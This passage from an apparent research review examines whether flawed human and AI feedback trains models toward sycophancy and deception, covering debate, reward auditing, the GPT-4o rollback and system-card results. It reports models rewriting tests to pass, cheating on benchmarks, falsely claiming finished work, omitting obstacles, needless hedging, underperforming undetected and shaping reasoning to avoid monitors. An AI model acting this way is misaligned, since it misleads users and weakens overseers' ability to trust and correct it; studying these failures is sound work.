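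Showing raters search results and quotations without a verdict worked better. Their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI rater was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. But this benefit disappeared once the raters had more practice. By then they judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly without help, and showing them the AI rater's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate on the hard sentences. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also describes how difficult it is to help judges who know that an AI is usually, but not always, right.

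A critic that gives its verdict can replace people's scattered mistakes with its own systematic ones. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example. Reviewers for a machine-learning conference rated a submitted paper 3, 6, 6 and 8, while four people who worked from the same AI-written critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The critique may have directed them to the right issues, or they may all have adopted its choice of issues, and four ratings are too few to tell. If they all adopted its choice, the error would also be harder to detect, because developers often take agreement between raters as a sign of reliability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people and AI agents doing AI safety research could similarly miss the same errors and become falsely confident that a system is safe.

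### Requiring a justification

Raters might make fewer mistakes if the model had to justify its answers. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can be easy to check and decisive. In policy or economics, the evidence usually allows several interpretations. Raters may also be predictably wrong about what counts as a good argument. A medieval Church official, for example, would have found a quotation from scripture more convincing than an astronomical observation.

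Experiments outside mathematics mostly support her. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model had to argue for its answers, and training made its arguments more convincing but its answers hardly more correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested justifications in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using programming problems and visual puzzles whose solutions could all be checked automatically. A stronger model proposed a solution and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The defence made judges more likely to accept both correct and incorrect solutions.

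The model can instead learn to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that a small verifier could check. Elasky and colleagues point out that this method rewards clear reasoning more directly than true conclusions.

### Debate between models

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Ideally, they break a difficult claim into smaller ones until they reach something that every judge gets right, such as whether ice floats in water. Cotra doubted that a question like "Is this action honest and harmless?" could be broken down this way. She knew of only one systematic experiment, which used people as debaters, and its conclusion was that dishonest debaters could often win.

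Later experiments were more encouraging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews three from 2023 and 2024, in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. But the researchers had assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so the comparison favored debate. In some of the experiments, the debaters could also quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped less when the judge could read it.

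Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages by showing the judge the whole problem and the proposed solution, and by letting the critic agree with the solution. They compared this debate with an unopposed defence of the solution. Their score averages the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate, in points |
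|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small differences could be chance. In the other three pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Reducing wrong acceptances helps training more than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

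Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking once a critic was present. Almost all the benefit came from one independent critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

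Results for other judges also vary. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) controls for what judges believed beforehand, so that earlier knowledge isn't counted as an effect of the debate. Debate helped people, but its effect on AI judges was inconsistent. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. In the fact-checking experiment, people who read two opposing AI arguments did no better than people without help. The sentences they checked were the hardest ones for the AI, and each side made its case only once.

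When the judge checks a critique and finds a real fault, debate removes an error instead of passing it to another judge. To that extent, Cotra was too pessimistic. But these experiments scored existing answers, whereas her objection is about what a model would learn if training rewarded it for winning. Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that, in debate and three other oversight games, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

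### Raters whose errors differ

Cotra illustrates the case for varied raters with an agent that earns reward for collecting gems in a maze. If every gem is yellow, the agent may learn to look for yellow things, but gems of many colours teach it to look for gems. Similarly, if raters have different biases, honesty might be the only thing that pleases them all. Developers could have a Republican score answers given to a Democrat. Cotra accepts that uncertainty about the rater could make a model less manipulative, but she expects it to look for clues about who is scoring. She also thinks some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone.

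Jain and colleagues combined crowdworkers' ratings of each sentence by majority vote, which raised accuracy from 75.1 to 80.6 per cent. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average. If every sentence were equally hard and raters made mistakes independently, a majority of five such raters would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The shortfall means that raters tended to be wrong about the same sentences, and voting doesn't correct mistakes that most raters share.

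Williams and colleagues trained assistants that learned to recognise the 2 per cent of users who rewarded harmful advice, which supports Cotra's point about clues. Her point about flattery holds less well. In the comparisons Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with users' invalid moral claims, but Community Alignment annotators did not. If a developer can tell which group judges better, switching to that group may therefore remove an error that more votes from the original group would not.

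### Feedback from written principles

An AI rater can apply written principles to every answer without getting tired or hurried. Cotra considers a related idea, instructing the model itself to act as a very wise and ethical person would after long thought. She objects that a model seeking approval would act the way its raters imagine such a person would, so its behavior might look better without actually improving.

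People can still introduce errors when they write the principles and when they check how the AI rater applies them. The well-meant rubrics that encouraged sycophancy in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment are an example of the first. AI raters also have their own biases. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time but favoured longer answers, their own writing, and answers in a particular position. Because the same judge scores every answer, a policy may learn these biases more easily than it would learn the habits of many different annotators.

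### Penalising agreement and testing for exploits

Developers can also correct the reward without changing how raters work. A penalty on agreement, like the one Shapira and colleagues derived, requires a program that recognises which answers to penalise. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained such a program, the auditor, against an opposing model, the hacker. The hacker searched for answers that the reward model overrated and tried to avoid detection, while the auditor learned to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activity.

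The auditor estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is sound, and the assistant's training then uses the reward

$$r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how severe the correction is. Suppose a flattering answer scores 6 and an honest one 5. If the auditor gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 1, their rewards become 0.6 and 4.5, and the honest answer wins.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. The sycophancy test measures whether the assistant sticks to a correct answer when the user disagrees.

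| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| With several reward models averaged | 49.8% | 66.9 |
| With a reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| With the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The auditor prevented nearly all of the increase in sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. Averaging reward models did less, probably because models fitted to the same choices have the same biases. But with the auditor, the assistant still gave in about as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

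The auditor learned what counts as a sound answer from the answers raters had preferred, which the researchers checked against known facts. Without those checks, it would have learned to treat the raters' misconceptions as sound. The method works best when the reward model is wrong in ways the developers can recognise.

Cotra's objection to adversarial tests concerns much more capable models. In her example, developers stage an apparent chance for Alex to rewrite its own scores and penalise it for trying. This would make Alex more cautious, because it couldn't always distinguish a trap from a real opportunity. But if Alex discovered a security flaw that no human knew about, it could be confident that nobody had staged it.

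An automated hacker can find exploits that people haven't thought of, which partly answers Cotra's objection. Beigi and colleagues also found that an auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped to suppress others, so it wasn't just relying on a memorised list. Bad behaviour also spread, and a hacker trained only to cheat at coding became 22.5 per cent more sycophantic. These results don't test Cotra's main point, because the experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are unlikely to discover security flaws that their testers can't.

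### Training without human labels

A developer can avoid raters' mistakes about a question by training the model on its own answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents search for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. These included sycophancy and deception (saying, under pressure, something the model knows to be false). Neither is specifically about misleading the people who score a model's answers.

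Of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In one version, the model answers a question and the user then objects, perhaps by asking whether it is sure. Training favours a reply that keeps to the first answer over one that gives in. The model may simply learn to contradict people. The best method for reducing deception avoided this by using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true. The model had to affirm the true statement and correct the false one.

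Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. For deception the average was 85 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for methods proposed by human researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Sycophancy was harder to correct, and the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap in two further runs. The improvements carried over to tests that the agents hadn't seen and to larger models. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) also reduced sycophancy with an automated system for further training.

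This kind of training trains the model not to let a user's opinion change its answer, but it can't correct a misconception the model already has. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* has the same limit. Chen and colleagues also warn that training a model to be consistent can reinforce its existing bad tendencies. They didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If a developer later trains the model on ratings that still favour agreement, the reward gap that caused the sycophancy will remain.

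The method also relies on the benchmark to judge results, and the Claude agents sometimes tried to exploit it. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it wrote training data that imitated the benchmark's format. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, but the monitor could have missed other cheating.

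### Correcting rewards afterwards

If developers discover that a model has misled a rater, they can replace its high score with a penalty. Cotra expects a capable model to respond by pursuing the final recorded score, after all revisions. It would learn to avoid only the lies that someone might later uncover. The original reward would also have already strengthened the behaviour, and a later penalty might not fully reverse that.

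Occasional audits could still remove the model's incentive to leave hidden flaws, such as the hole in the login page, unless it can predict which flaws the audits will miss. But someone must eventually recognise the error. Hindsight feedback worked for simulated shoppers because they found out what they had bought, but it can't correct a misconception that everyone keeps.

Withholding reward from an exploit may not get rid of it either. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests that scored them. Both models rewrote the tests from the start, but the new tests still contained checks that their programs failed, so they earned little reward. After about ten training steps, they tried to solve the problems honestly. Most of the problems were too hard for them, and after about 25 steps they went back to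 cheating, this time with tests that always passed.

On easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly, while the other returned to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions counted in each step, both models returned to cheating sooner. These results support Cotra's view that a model may look for another exploit after one stops earning reward, but they also show that honest work can persist when it earns enough reward, at least for a model that can do the task.

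Wu and Tang then lowered the reward during training when a pattern of internal activity associated with taking shortcuts was unusually strong. They found this pattern by comparing pairs of sentences about everyday subjects. Lowering the reward suppressed cheating more reliably than removing the pattern while the model was writing. A model might still learn to cheat without producing the pattern, in which case the training would have made cheating harder to detect.

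The patterns for deception and for awareness of being evaluated matched the cheating less closely than the shortcut pattern did. These models may therefore have been taking the easiest route to a reward while barely representing a rater to mislead.

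## What deployed assistants show

Commercial assistants learn from feedback containing errors that nobody introduced on purpose, and they have far more users than any research model has had. But developers rarely publish what they rewarded, so outsiders can usually see only the resulting behaviour. OpenAI made an exception in 2025, after it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

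On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model is given before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

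OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training in more detail.

OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

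OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers show how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while other signals score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If those other signals carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering answer leads by

$$3w-(1-w)=4w-1.$$

When $w$ is 0.1, honesty leads flattery by 0.6 points. If developers separately test two changes that each raise $w$ to 0.2, honesty still leads by 0.2 points in both tests. Applied together, the changes raise $w$ to 0.3, and flattery leads by 0.2 points.

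### Tests and trials before the release

OpenAI first ran the new model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's guidelines discouraged it.

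OpenAI then gave the updated model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

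The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users regularly approve of flattery, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter and then score well in the trial for doing so. The expert testers judged the model differently, which may be why they noticed something.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add an optional early testing phase and give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would bring ratings closer to the eventual outcome, as hindsight feedback did for the simulated shoppers, but satisfaction is still a form of approval.

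### What the GPT-4o case leaves open

This is the clearest public case of approval working against users' interests. The developer named the approval signal it had added, and people who tried the model liked it, but the developer then judged the model bad for users and withdrew it. In most other reported cases of flattering assistants, nobody outside the company knows what training rewarded.

The causal explanation is still OpenAI's own early assessment. The company wrote that each change "may have played a part", but neither account compares the update with a version trained without the user ratings or gives figures for how often the model was sycophantic before and after. It is therefore unclear whether the ratings caused most of the increase in sycophancy or only a little of it.

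Not all users were mistaken. Many complained within days, and their feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem. People may have enjoyed individual replies but tired of the flattery later, which would fit the company's remark about short-term feedback. Or the complaints and the high ratings may have come from different people.

The two accounts describe training signals and behaviour, and neither reports a test of what the model was trying to do. Some later descriptions include a motive. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. But a model with a habit of encouragement or a sincere but wrong idea of kindness would have produced the same replies. The new system prompt removed much of the problem overnight, but that doesn't identify the motive, because all three kinds of model might follow a new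 instruction.

### Sycophancy in later models

Developers have since reported better results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, and that its more capable Opus and Mythos models were better aligned overall than Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes results on user wellbeing and mental health as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5, with slightly more even-handed answers on politics. These comparisons show whether Anthropic's models improved relative to one another, but they don't measure how often a current model flatters users.

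The seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, don't mention sycophancy. The closest results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from tests that use long conversations with simulated users to check, among other things, whether a model encourages emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two cheaper models released later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did about as well as the models they replaced.

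Independent studies often test older models. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine. After each answer, a simulated user claimed the opposite. The models abandoned a correct answer in 13 to 27.5 per cent of trials. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", they changed their answer in 4 to 11 per cent.

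However, the figures don't fit together well. On average, 19.4 per cent of answers went from right to wrong under pressure and 6.1 per cent from wrong to right, so accuracy should have fallen by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3 points from the single-question baseline. The models were also right only 60 per cent of the time initially, so a model with a good estimate of its own uncertainty could reasonably give some weight to the user's opinion, even if its only objective were to answer correctly.

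Reducing agreement can also produce the opposite fault. Anthropic qualified its favorable report on Sonnet 5 by mentioning "wet blanket" responses. Horn complained in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* (November 2026) that current OpenAI and Anthropic models add needless caveats and small disagreements even when the answer is simply yes or no. Horn suggests that the models may be avoiding sycophancy, imitating knowledgeable people or repeating what training rewarded. This is one user's impression, and Horn considers the fault less serious than GPT-4o's flattery. But if raters regularly mistake caveats for careful thought, a model could score low on sycophancy while pleasing them in a new way.

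### False reports of finished work

An assistant can also mislead people about its own work. OpenAI tested whether models falsely claimed to have completed actions, run checks or had access to tools during coding tasks. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the models received questions that normally require a web search, but the search tool was broken. The table shows how often they did not mention the broken tool in their final answer, along with results from two other evaluations.

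| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't disclose the broken search tool (updated test) | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Serious misconduct in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Less serious misconduct in simulated coding work | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

The coding simulation replayed the final step of 54,218 real tasks from OpenAI's staff, and an AI monitor looked for misconduct. Serious misconduct meant actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. Less serious misconduct included exaggerating confidence or success. Deception and concealed uncertainty both became less common, but the monitor still flagged something in about one task in seven. The deception tests used tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and left out OpenAI's usual instructions against it, so they don't show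 how often deception occurs in ordinary use.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the research task on AI model welfare. Astra sometimes repeated its false claims when questioned afterwards. Apollo also found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misconduct as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

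OpenAI's coding simulation partly addresses Apollo's concern. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of those tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model did so, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. However, a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so OpenAI may not have excluded every task where this happened.

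The improvement didn't continue in every respect. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested.

### MIRI's review of reward hacking

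Other evidence concerns models that cheat on tests. Rogero (2026) reviews it in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for MIRI. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to be lethal if developers build it with current methods, and campaigns for an international halt to its development. It therefore has a reason to emphasise alarming cases, but the review also includes reassuring results.

Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Early systems exploited simple faults in a game or simulator. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. The coding company Cursor examined 731 attempts at software problems by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63 per cent of the successful ones. In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently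 to cheat on their tests.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. On the ImpossibleBench benchmark, more capable models also generally cheated more, except for Claude models, but on SpecBench they cheated less. The evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested. Results from another benchmark suggest that models that behave well on standard problems may cheat on harder versions.

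Newer results add to the uncertainty. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the testing company Gray Swan measured cheating in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, while the rates were 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ability alone is unlikely to determine how often models cheat, since one of the most capable had the lowest rate. Differences in how the companies train their models probably explain much of the variation. Gray Swan pays for these public assessments itself, though it has also tested models in collaboration with OpenAI.

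OpenAI reports a similar improvement on a test it built after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

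### Mistaken raters and faulty tests

Most of the cases in MIRI's review don't involve a rater who misjudged an answer. For example, when a model writes a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results, an automatic test accepts it because the test is incomplete. Such cases support the broad claim that training and testing on a score encourage models to exploit the score's faults, but they aren't evidence that people approve of the wrong things. A developer can reduce them by writing better tests, without changing how anyone rates a conversation.

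One case that Rogero describes does come from a mistaken rater, although the rater was an AI model. OpenAI had created a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable answers that didn't. Models trained on its scores learned to mention these creatures, which nobody had intended, and OpenAI then used their outputs to train further models, which strengthened the habit. The cause is unusually clear because the habit is so odd and OpenAI could trace it to one set of scores. A bias toward confident or flattering answers would be much harder to trace, since good answers can have those qualities too.

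OpenAI also corrects for a known bias in the grading of its health tests. A longer answer has more chances to meet the grader's criteria, even if the extra length makes it less useful. On one test designed around clinicians' work, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score drops from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers, and its score drops from 57.2 to 51.8. Without the correction, a developer who chose between models by their scores would favour longer answers. In describing this test, OpenAI doesn't say whether it applies the same correction in training.

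False reports of finished work are harder to classify. A user who can't check a program may approve a false report that it works, the kind of rater error that Lang and colleagues modelled. But the same report could come from training on automatic tests that score the program but not what the model writes about it. It could also be a habit learned from pretraining text, where people who describe their work usually say it succeeded.

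OpenAI suggests that deceiving users may reflect a general tendency to put finishing the task before safety considerations, and it attributes misconduct in coding mostly to overeagerness and a loose reading of instructions. A model like that would be trying to complete the task rather than win approval. Without the training data and scores, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

These reports also occur in ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of people working with coding assistants and found that the assistants falsely claimed success and tried to weaken monitoring or review at high rates. According to Rogero, nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. The transcripts show what users encounter, but not which reward produced the behaviour.

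The two kinds of failure can also change separately. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios, but it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A developer who measured only cheating would have concluded that the model had improved.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the motive

Suppose an assistant praises a weak business plan. Let $A$ be the possibility that it is seeking approval, $C$ the possibility that it cares about the user but has a bad habit of praising, and $e$ the praise. Probability theory gives

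$$\frac{P(A\mid e)}{P(C\mid e)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(e\mid A)}{P(e\mid C)}.$$

If both kinds of model would praise 60 per cent of weak plans, the last fraction is 1, so the praise doesn't change the odds, and neither would a thousand more conversations of the same kind.

The lower rates of flattery that Anthropic and OpenAI report are also consistent with both approval-seeking and caring about users. Once developers penalise flattery, an approval-seeking model stops because flattery no longer scores well, while a caring model loses a bad habit.

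Some apparent flattery may just be poor judgement. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the model overestimates how new a minor variation on existing work is. This could be flattery, since researchers would probably enjoy hearing that their idea is original, but a model that wanted to help them and was bad at judging originality would make the same mistake.

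Distinguishing approval-seeking from care for users requires cases where the expected rating changes but the user's interests stay the same. Ordinary conversations rarely provide such cases. For example, a user who mentions being a doctor can spot more medical errors than most people but also needs a different answer, so a model with either motive would change its response.

Experiments can vary only the score a model expects. According to Rogero, when Højmark and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 beliefs that put the grader in conflict with users and developers, the model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training progressed. This is better evidence of reward-seeking than any count of flattering replies. But the experiment covered one model from 2025 and used beliefs the researchers had planted, and a grading algorithm is different from a user whose approval a model might seek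 in conversation.

Apollo's research task varied the information about harm instead. When the instructions explained how false data would damage the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs, whereas the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. A model that cared about the harm would respond this way, but so would one that took the explanation as a sign of what its evaluators wanted.

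Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, but this reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers asked Astra to underperform on tests without being noticed, it was able to. OpenAI says it has found no sign that Astra hides complex reasoning inside unrelated text. But Astra can do more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, and a decision to please a user may need very little reasoning.
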